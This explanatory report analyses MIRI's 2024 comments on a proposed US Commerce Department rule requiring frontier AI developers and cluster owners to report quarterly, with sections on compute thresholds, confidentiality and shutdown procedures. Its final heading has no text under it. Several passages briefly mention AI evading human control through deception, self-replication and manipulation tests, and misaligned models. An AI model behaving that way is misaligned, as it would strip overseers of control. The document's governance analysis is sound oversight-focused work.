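# MIRI's comments on the 2024 US proposal to make frontier AI developers report to the Commerce Department

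## The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industry. The rule would require developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to BIS every quarter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, sent BIS an 11-page reply dated 11 October 2024, signed by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of its Technical Governance Team. MIRI (2024) supported the rule and asked BIS to collect more information, in some cases sooner.

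The AI models at issue consist of model weights, billions of numbers that determine a model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a computing cluster (a set of networked machines) processes a large body of data and adjusts the numbers as it goes. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and BIS proposed to use that number to decide who must report.

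### The executive order and the law behind it

The rule began with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

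In section 4.2, Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose two reporting duties. Companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models" would have to keep the government informed about those models. Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a potential large-scale computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

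A dual-use foundation model, as the order defines it, meets five conditions:

- it learned from broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it works across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

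Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model still counts even if its developer ships it with safeguards against these uses.

The last condition depends on what a model can do, and a developer cannot know that for certain before training it. Biden therefore told the Secretary to set technical conditions as well, and supplied interim ones that use computing power as a proxy for danger.

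The power to compel reports came from the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in September 1950, after war broke out in Korea, and modelled it on the president's wartime powers of the 1940s. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes the parts still in force, which let a president put government contracts ahead of other customers' orders, expand production through loans and purchases, and use general powers that include assessing industry. Each major use has to serve the national defence, a term that Congress has gradually widened to include homeland security and recovery from natural disasters.

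BIS relied on section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). But under the wording of Section 705, the president keeps the power to demand information for two years after the Act is no longer in effect.

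Because BIS was relying on a defence power, it had to show that AI matters to defence production. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to improve accuracy and manoeuvrability, that makers of satellites and radar use them to separate signals from noise, and that cybersecurity firms use them to detect attacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could extend these uses, and other countries are working to build them into their own forces, so BIS argued that American defence firms will need them too. It concluded that the government has to know how many companies are building such models or own the hardware to do it, how safe and reliable the models are, how well their developers protect them from cyberattack, and which dangerous capabilities an adversary might use against the United States.

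The tests for dangerous capabilities, which drew most public attention, come last in this chain. One of BIS's stated aims was to judge whether the government should "stimulate development of dual-use foundation models". Lawyers suggested in Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) that the Act itself was a practical reason for the emphasis on national security. They also took the emphasis as a sign that the government was keen to buy and use such systems. Both readings fit the text, and the first explains why a rule about AI safety testing opens with military equipment.

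### From a single survey to a standing rule

BIS first used the power for a one-off survey. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the step among the order's completed tasks.

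The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the January survey as a pilot in its 9 September press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The proposed rule would make reporting a permanent duty by adding section 702.7 to the regulations under which BIS already surveys industry. Companies that had answered the survey in full would report only what had changed since.

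A proposed rule has no legal force. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may send written comments, and the agency then decides whether to issue a final rule, with or without changes. Rules under the Defense Production Act are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, but section 709 (*Public participation in rulemaking* in the U.S. Code) keeps the core of the procedure. The agency must allow at least 30 days for comment, consider every comment it receives in that time, and publish written responses with the final rule. If it never issues a final rule, it doesn't have to respond in writing. BIS allowed exactly 30 days, and MIRI dated its letter on the last day.

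### Who would report

The rule applies to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens, lawful permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. Organisations include universities and nonprofits as well as companies. The definition excludes companies formed under foreign law.

A covered person would have to notify BIS if they met either of two triggers or planned to within six months. The first is a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The second is acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above a set speed. BIS took both triggers from the executive order but changed the second, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out to its clients that the networking figure was higher than in the order.

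| | Executive Order 14110 (interim) | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | more than 10^26 operations | the same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations | left for a separate survey |
| Cluster: theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster: network speed | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
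| Cluster: location | all machines in a single datacenter | no such condition |

The higher network speed narrows the cluster trigger by exempting clusters with slower links. Removing the single-datacenter condition broadens it, because machines in several buildings could count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. If machine A connects to B and B to C, all three count as one cluster, even if A and C have no direct link.

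BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, counts as two operations. Cluster owners must state their machines' speed "without sparsity", meaning without the speedup that chips get from skipping zeros. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included later fine-tuning as well as the initial pre-training. It did not say whether a developer should add the operations from both when checking a model against the threshold.

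BIS wrote that it intended the rule for dual-use foundation models, but under the regulatory text, "any AI model training run" above the threshold triggers the reporting requirement. A developer would have to notify BIS even if it argued that its model was harmless.

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, performs 10^20 operations a second and would reach the 10^26 threshold for training runs in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum because machines spend time moving data and waiting for one another. At 40% utilisation, the same cluster would need about 29 days. A cluster a tenth as fast would need about 290 days at the same utilisation. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but whoever conducted the training run would still have to report the run.

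### The quarterly cycle

Developers would email notifications to BIS on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each would cover the activities planned for the following six months, so BIS would normally hear of a planned run twice before it began, if the developer planned that far ahead. But a month-long run that a developer decided on in late April could be over before the July notification, and MIRI asked for prompt reports in such cases.

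The notification is short. BIS then sends more substantive questions, which the company has 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS finds the notification or an answer incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 if the new version is also incomplete. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to respond, though it can ask for more time.

A company with nothing further to report must still write to BIS in each of the next seven quarters to affirm that it has no applicable activities. If the rule had been in force, a company that notified BIS of a run in April 2025 and then did no more large-scale work would have had to keep writing until January 2027.

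BIS's questions must address four topics:

1. current or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cyber protections for the training process;
2. who owns and who possesses the model weights, and how they protect them;
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its flaws, and what the company has done in response;
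4. other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that concern national security.

The list is a minimum, and BIS kept the right to ask about other things. Computing clusters have no topic of their own, although they have their own reporting trigger and Biden had asked for their location and capacity. Under the third topic, a company would report the results of any tests it had run, including those on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to replicate itself. The rule would not require a company to run tests, seek permission before training, or stop if the results were bad.

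### Confidentiality, penalties and burden

Companies would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) some of their most valuable secrets. Section 705(d) of the Act forbids the government to publish or disclose information that the president deems confidential, or for which the company requests confidential treatment, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. Under its existing regulations, *Industrial Base Surveys*, BIS deems every survey answer confidential, even without a request. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the bureau, decides whether to disclose information. An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. These provisions cover deliberate disclosure but do not prescribe how BIS should guard its files against a foreign intelligence service.

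The same maximum penalties apply to a company or person that wilfully fails to answer. BIS can also issue a subpoena. If the company ignores it, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a firm that can afford a training run of this size, so the pressure to comply would come mainly from the courts and the possible prison term.

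BIS estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It wrote the rule for the next generation of models, noting that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. It estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or some 83 hours a quarter. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the technology advanced, but added that updating the thresholds might limit the increase.

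The agency invited comment on the whole proposal and named three matters of particular interest:

1. the quarterly notification schedule, and any alternatives that would still bring in timely reports;
2. collection and storage, since BIS recognised that the information would be "extremely sensitive";
3. the collection thresholds, including the revised definition of a cluster.

MIRI took up these three in the same order, then added its own list of questions for BIS to put to companies.

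## What MIRI's letter asked BIS to change and to ask

MIRI used the first five pages of its letter to answer BIS on the schedule, the handling of information and the thresholds. It filled most of the other six with 31 questions, many in several parts, for BIS to ask companies.

### When companies should report

MIRI accepted quarterly notifications that cover the next six months. It added that "any reduction in the reporting frequency below six months would make it insufficient", which could mean either that companies should report at least every six months or that each report should cover at least the next six months. On the first reading, BIS could halve the number of reports and still satisfy MIRI. MIRI probably did not want this, since it asked elsewhere for faster reporting, but a company that preferred half-yearly reports could have quoted the sentence.

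The first of MIRI's two proposed amendments would require companies to report unplanned developments as they happen. A company that unexpectedly decides to train a model above the threshold would have to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. MIRI argued that developers in a fast-moving field cannot foresee all their work for the next six months. It also worried that a fixed reporting schedule would tempt companies to start risky runs just after reporting.

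Suppose a company sends its notification on 15 April and decides on 20 April to start a run above the threshold. The proposed rule would not require it to tell BIS until 15 July. If BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers would be due on 14 August. MIRI's amendment would require the company to tell BIS by about 27 April, 79 days sooner, and the answers would then be due by about 27 May. But if the run began at once on a cluster at the reporting threshold and took 29 days, it would end on 19 May. BIS would know about the run while it was under way but might not receive the details until after it ended. MIRI did not ask BIS to shorten the 30 days that companies have to answer.

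The amendment would also close a gap in the regulatory text. BIS explained in the Federal Register that companies would report on the past quarter as well as on their plans, but the text requires them to identify activities "planned in the six months following notification". A company that began and finished a training run between two notification dates could argue that it did not have to report the run.

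MIRI also wanted companies to promptly report other "significant, unanticipated developments" and departures from their stated plans. BIS would have to define these terms before it could enforce this requirement. A company can easily tell whether a run exceeds 10^26 operations, but it may not know whether a better prompting method counts as significant, and it would face criminal penalties for wilfully failing to report.

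MIRI's second amendment would make the interval between reports proportional to the typical length of large training runs. MIRI expected that the interval might have to shrink as AI systems took over more AI research. But training runs may not get shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that frontier runs will lengthen until they reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. MIRI's formula, applied literally, would then give BIS fewer reports.

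A training run of a given size takes less time in a larger data centre. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. OpenAI's original run took 90 to 100 days. The length of the largest runs is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a company can produce a model that BIS would want to know about. MIRI partly allowed for this. It wrote that run length might stop being the main metric, and asked BIS to set up a process for updating the interval.

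### Training compute as a measure of danger

Both thresholds are based on compute, the field's word for computation. MIRI called the compute used in training an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities and risks, but the best measure available. It cited *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which gives the fullest case for the measure. A developer can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before training starts, and the company that supplies the machines can check the figure. Tests of what a model can do track risk more closely, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and that the precautions a developer must take should depend on the results of the examination. BIS proposed to use compute in this way.

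MIRI gave four reasons why a model might be more dangerous than one would expect from its training compute: better algorithms, fine-tuning, other improvements after training, and compute used to run the model.

MIRI wrote that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, after two years, or three halvings, a developer could match a 10^26-operation run with an eighth as many operations, 1.25 × 10^25, and would not have to report. The estimate is imprecise. The paper puts the halving time between about 5 and 14 months, which gives anything from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.0 × 10^25 operations after two years. It measured only pre-training, the long first stage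 in which a model learns from general data.

Fine-tuning and other improvements come after that stage. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured how much more training compute would have brought the same gain as each technique. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. In one example, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, and the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results, and many of the gains apply only to particular tasks. Still, on those tasks, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and given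 improvements worth a fivefold increase in compute would perform like a model at the reporting threshold.

BIS's definition of training already included fine-tuning, so the rule covered more than the "pre-training compute" that MIRI criticised. But including fine-tuning would have made little difference where it added only 0.1%, or even 1%, to a developer's count of operations.

MIRI's example for inference compute (the compute spent running a model) was o1, a new OpenAI model that became more capable when it had more compute to work through a problem.

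### What later evidence says about the threshold

MIRI's eight-month figure describes progress up to 2023, and some later estimates are close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, including that of Ho and colleagues, with halving times between six and eight months. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled one estimate of the compute needed to run models with three of the compute needed to train them, and got an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year.

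Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less training compute, and finds a median improvement of about tenfold a year, by a method its authors consider quite unreliable. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is also tenfold when post-training is included. The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute. This gave 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how MIRI averaged the lines. It forecast about 20-fold for the following year.

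| Source | Scope | Improvement per year (range) | Operations needed after two years to match a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.8x–5.3x) | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | matched pairs of models | 10x (2x–400x) | 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | all training | 10x (2x–50x) | 10^24 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | all training, forecast | 20x (2x–200x) | 2.5 × 10^23 |

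The last column assumes that each rate holds for two years. The fast estimates deserve caution because they come from trend lines fitted to a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that such lines have occasionally implied improvements of 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found 16- to 26-fold plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought those figures overstated algorithmic progress.

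There is also evidence that small developers gain less from better algorithms than any single rate of progress suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as compute grows. If that pattern holds, a threshold stays effective for longer against developers with little compute. But Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from tiny models, and their experiments left out improvements in data.

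MIRI's point about post-training has held up best. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet GPT-5 was better at useful tasks such as coding. Developers had found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

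The same change weakens an argument in the paper MIRI had cited. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore fine-tuning compute, partly because it was usually about 1% of pre-training compute and no more than about 14% in the large cases they knew of. By September 2025, developers were increasing post-training compute much faster than pre-training compute. BIS left unclear whether developers should add the two together, and the answer could now determine whether a developer has to report.

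Inference is harder to fit into a rule about training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither Biden's order nor the European Union's AI Act sets any requirements for inference, and suggests that heavy inference compute might let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise take 10^26. The proposed rule partly addressed this, because its trigger for computing clusters depended on how much training the hardware could do, whatever the owner used it for. The owner of a large enough data centre would have to report even if it was used only for inference.

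Developers still trained models above 10^26 operations. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, four months after the letter. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while missing some capable models trained with less compute.

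MIRI asked for regular updates to the threshold but argued only for lowering it. Heim and Koessler had also given reasons to raise a threshold, because experience may show that models above it pose little risk, and because cheaper computing brings in smaller firms that find compliance harder. MIRI did not propose a number or comment on the new definition of a cluster, although BIS had specifically invited comments on that definition.

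### Three tiers of confidentiality

MIRI agreed that the reports would be extremely sensitive, but insisted that BIS should not use this as an excuse to collect too little. It proposed three levels of protection.

The highest tier would cover what MIRI calls algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished insights that would help others build powerful AI. MIRI compared them to weapons designs and expected foreign governments to try to steal them. The locations of model weights and the details of cybersecurity measures would probably belong in this tier too. The middle tier would hold information for selected agencies and trusted partners. MIRI gave the example of dangerous-capability test results, which it said BIS should probably share with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced models. The lowest tier would hold general information that could do little harm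 if disclosed.

The lowest tier would be public, but BIS's own regulations make every answer confidential. BIS could amend those regulations, but not section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which normally lets companies keep even harmless facts confidential on request. In practice, the public tier could therefore hold only what companies were willing to release.

Sharing with other agencies fits existing practice better. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS conducts surveys at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department and NASA, and the AI Safety Institute, like BIS, was part of the Commerce Department. Sharing with "trusted partners" outside government would raise the disclosure problem again.

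The top tier raises a different problem because MIRI wanted BIS to ask for algorithmic secrets it would not otherwise hold. A single office would then have the most valuable secrets of several competing companies. MIRI acknowledged that a leak would be a serious liability for data centres, and said that BIS would need secure storage and staff with the expertise to assess what it received.

### Questions about computing clusters

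The 31 questions fall into seven groups, which MIRI matched to the topics in the rule.

| Group | What companies would report | Topic in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster location and use | chips, connections, expansion plans, power, customers, hardware sales, share of training and inference | current and planned work; model weights; proposed fifth topic |
| Cluster security | certifications, access to hardware, activity logs | as above |
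| Cluster emergencies | how to shut the cluster down, and who decides | as above |
| Development practices | fine-tuning projects, new training methods, unpublished breakthroughs | current and planned work |
| Model capabilities | dangerous-capability tests, AI used in AI research, internal forecasts | red-team results; current and planned work |
| Developer security | access to weights and secrets, staff vetting and departures, incidents | current and planned work; model weights |
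| Developer emergencies | shutdown protocols, criteria, drills | other safety information |

MIRI wanted a fifth topic, covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters, because the rule's four topics all concern dual-use foundation models. Biden's order had required reports on large clusters too. Under the rule, a company that rented out machines but trained no models would have to notify BIS and might then receive questions mainly about models.

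BIS could ask about clusters without the addition, since its questions "may not be limited to" the four listed topics. But the rule also says that the questions must address every listed topic. Adding clusters as a fifth topic would therefore require BIS to ask about them, and later officials could not drop those questions without amending the rule.

Any owner would already have the records to answer some of the cluster questions, such as those on the number of chips and the electricity used, but would need new records to answer others. MIRI asked for "Know Your Customer" data, based on the kind of identity checks banks carry out, on clients who buy significant amounts of compute. This included customers below the reporting threshold, because a developer might split its work to stay under the limit. MIRI also wanted owners to state how much of each cluster went to training, to inference and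 to tasks unrelated to AI, and recognised that providers would have to find out what their customers were doing.

This inquiry is manageable for a customer that rents thousands of chips for months. Ansari points out that inference arrives as a high volume of small, automated requests, and that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy. MIRI asked only for proportions, so a provider could perhaps rely on customers' declarations, though the figures would be less reliable. The categories also don't make clear where experiments belong. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, ahead of final training runs and inference.

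### Shutting down a cluster or a model

MIRI asked BIS to ask cluster owners for their procedures in different emergencies, including "critical AI safety issues". Owners would state where someone can shut the cluster down, the steps in a complete shutdown, the chain of command and who is authorised to start the shutdown. MIRI's stated purposes were to handle emergencies and to prevent critically dangerous AI development or deployment.

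Its example was a fire at a French data centre, where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no universal cut-off. The fire began at OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg at 00:35 on 10 March 2021. According to the fire service's account, in an article quoted on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers, the site had no general cut-off device and the power went off at 03:28. This supports MIRI's figure if the three hours are counted from the start of the fire. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* gives two hours, which fits if the count starts when the electricity company's crew arrived at 01:20.

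Official investigators reported a different sequence, according to DCD's *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters*. The electricity company cut the supply at a substation at 01:30, but the burning building still had power at 02:14. Backup generators had started automatically.

Engineers build data centres to keep running when the grid fails, so cutting grid power may not shut one down. The fire is weaker evidence about AI, because an operator in control of its machines can end a training run with a software command. A physical cut-off matters if the operator loses that control or refuses an order to stop.

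MIRI wanted BIS to ask AI developers a parallel set of questions about how they would shut down or contain dangerous development or deployment, who could decide to do so and by what criteria, and how they would notify the authorities. BIS would also ask how often they rehearsed and what they had learned. MIRI noted that OpenAI had already promised safety drills at least once a year. The questions would not require anyone to have a plan, but MIRI hoped that having to answer them would encourage companies without a plan to write one.

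### Questions about how developers work

The proposed rule already covered the results of red-team tests. MIRI added three items to the dangers BIS had named: military research, the ability to pursue long tasks independently, and the ability to speed up AI research. It also wanted BIS to ask companies about planned models as well as current ones, and to request their internal forecasts of when significant advances would come.

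MIRI also proposed that BIS ask companies how they were using AI in their own research, and about any breakthroughs in training efficiency that went well beyond public knowledge. These questions have become more important since 2024. Tadepalli modelled whether AI systems that improve AI could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without more chips or researchers. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli also found that developers publish different statistics on how much AI speeds up their research, with no agreed standard measure. BIS could have used its powers to collect the missing data, but it would have had to specify what to measure, because MIRI's wording, which invites companies to "provide details", would have produced descriptions that are hard to compare.

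The security questions go deepest into a company's internal affairs. Under the proposed rule, developers would report how they protect training and model weights. MIRI wanted BIS to also ask about team structure, limits on what teams share, background checks, measures against insider threats, recent incidents and near misses, and safeguards against the transfer of technology abroad. It also wanted details of employees who had recently left, especially those with access to sensitive information. A departing engineer can take an algorithmic secret without copying a file, which explains the interest. But the answers would give the government information about people not suspected of anything, and MIRI did not say what BIS should do with it.

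MIRI did not estimate the burden of answering its 31 questions. BIS's estimate for the proposed rule works out at about 83 hours per company per quarter if 15 companies report. That is less than three hours per question, which is hardly enough to compile a first set of test results or customer records. Later reports would take less work, since much of the information on buildings, certifications and procedures changes slowly. The continuing burden would fall on cloud providers that had to keep track of what their customers were running.

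## How the letter fits MIRI's strategy

In 2024 MIRI's main policy goal was a worldwide stop to the development of the most advanced AI. The rule it supported in its letter to BIS would not have stopped any development, but MIRI's strategy papers from that year suggest how the rule fit that goal. If governments would not stop AI development immediately, MIRI wanted them to be able to stop it later.

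### From alignment research to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky later rejected that assumption, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In December 2020 MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that its latest research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed.

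In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would give policy and communications priority over research. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had lost hope that alignment researchers would succeed in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than it expected. He still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

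Bourgon also set out a fallback for governments that lacked the will to halt. MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or impose an indefinite moratorium later. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* defined the term more fully in May. Governments and AI companies would plan ahead, set up international controls on computing power that could halt any dangerous AI development, and agree on workable procedures for using them.

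The people who wrote to BIS belonged to a new group with its own aims. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists four:

1. coordination, to make international agreements effective and reduce racing between developers;
2. security, to limit the harm from misaligned, misused or stolen models;
3. development safeguards, so that dangerous AI development could be shut down if there were broad international agreement on the need;
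4. regulation, to prepare for coming risks and identify when safety plans are likely to fail.

The third aim is the off switch in other words, and the letter to BIS most directly served the fourth.

Bourgon said MIRI's status as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code somewhat limited its policy work. The code restricts how much a charity may lobby on legislation. But it generally does not count comments on an agency's draft rule as lobbying, so MIRI could write to BIS freely.

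### What an off switch would need

MIRI did not mention an off switch or an international agreement in the letter. It came closest when it wrote in the opening that the reports might be crucial for "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development", and when it suggested questions about shutting down clusters. The link to MIRI's strategy is therefore partly inferred, but later work by the same team supports it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) lists about 400 research questions for AI governance and names transparency reporting requirements among the modest government actions that could prepare the way for an off switch. Several of its questions resemble those that MIRI had wanted BIS to ask.

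| What an off switch needs | Barnett and Scher's questions, 2025 | MIRI's requests to BIS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the computing power | Where are the chips, and how could governments monitor them? | location, chips, power use, hardware sales |
| Turning it off | Does a data centre have several independent ways to shut down? | where and how to shut a cluster down completely |
| Knowing who decides | What is the chain of command for stopping AI training in the US? | each company's chain of command and authorised staff |
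| Knowing when to act | Which capabilities should trigger a shutdown, and when will they arrive? | test results, internal forecasts, use of AI in AI research |
| Limiting the spread | How can developers protect weights and algorithmic secrets? | access controls, staff vetting, departures |

The last row matters because a government can't shut down a model that other people have already copied. Barnett and Scher ask how widely AI could spread before an off switch became impossible.

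The proposed rule would have given the Commerce Department only information, and little of it about clusters owned by foreign companies. But Barnett and Scher ask what the smallest workable off switch would be, and give the example of one that operates only within the United States. A national register of large clusters and planned training runs would be a reasonable start on such a switch.

MIRI also raised shutdowns in two letters to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June, its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) asked for procedures to ensure that operators could deactivate a generative AI system even when they had strong economic or social incentives not to. In September, its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on the draft NIST AI 800-1, asked for procedures to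 withdraw models quickly if they proved unacceptably dangerous. MIRI thus raised shutdowns with two agencies in response to three quite different documents, which makes it more likely that its questions to BIS came from its strategy than from the wording of the rule.

In its September letter, MIRI wanted developers' safety documentation to be public by default, with exceptions for dangerous information. In its letter to BIS, it asked for tiers of confidentiality instead, probably because BIS would be collecting model security details and unpublished training methods.

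### Why the letter does not mention extinction

MIRI's communications manager had written in May that many people at other organisations privately agreed with MIRI but gave the public a "watered-down version of the message". The manager said MIRI would be blunt, because only the full message could persuade governments to take strong enough action. Yet five months later MIRI told BIS that its main reasons for supporting the rule were to prepare for future developments and to understand the current state of AI. It cited national security to justify several groups of questions. The letter did not mention extinction or misalignment, or say that MIRI wanted a worldwide halt.

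The rule's basis in defence law explains much of this, because officials could more easily use comments about national security. MIRI's letters to NIST also suggest that it adapted its comments to each agency's subject. The June draft covered the risks of generative AI in general. In response, MIRI warned of threats to "even human survival" and asked NIST to make misalignment a separate category of risk. The September draft covered only misuse by malicious people. MIRI accepted that limit and wrote that it looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment.

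But the rule's legal basis doesn't fully explain why MIRI didn't discuss misalignment directly. Biden's order had listed evading human control as an example of danger, so MIRI could have discussed misalignment while staying on the rule's subject. It touched on the problem only by asking for tests of manipulation and self-replication.

Another possible but less convincing explanation is that MIRI's communications team wrote the May strategy, while researchers wrote the letter. The communications team named policymakers and their staff as its main audience and especially hoped to reach advisers with national security experience, a description that fits BIS officials well.

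### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, one of the letter's two signers, had disagreed with MIRI's new priorities in a footnote to the January update. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but wanted research to remain a major focus. Thiergart thought that government science advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. Thiergart's priorities for the next one to two years included working out how to regulate with sound metrics. Thiergart expected more from influencing AI companies and building agreement among researchers than from "substantial regulatory success" within one to three years.

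The letter is close to the kind of work Thiergart had recommended. It addresses a regulator, discusses how well training compute measures risk, and makes no philosophical case. MIRI could also support a new rule while expecting little from regulation, since a comment takes little effort and some of the questions might influence companies directly.

Thiergart's preferences may also have contributed to the restrained tone. Peter Barnett, the other signer, was willing to be blunter elsewhere. Seven months later, he and Scher opened their research agenda, addressed partly to the US national security community, with a warning of human extinction.

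### Asking for tests that MIRI distrusted

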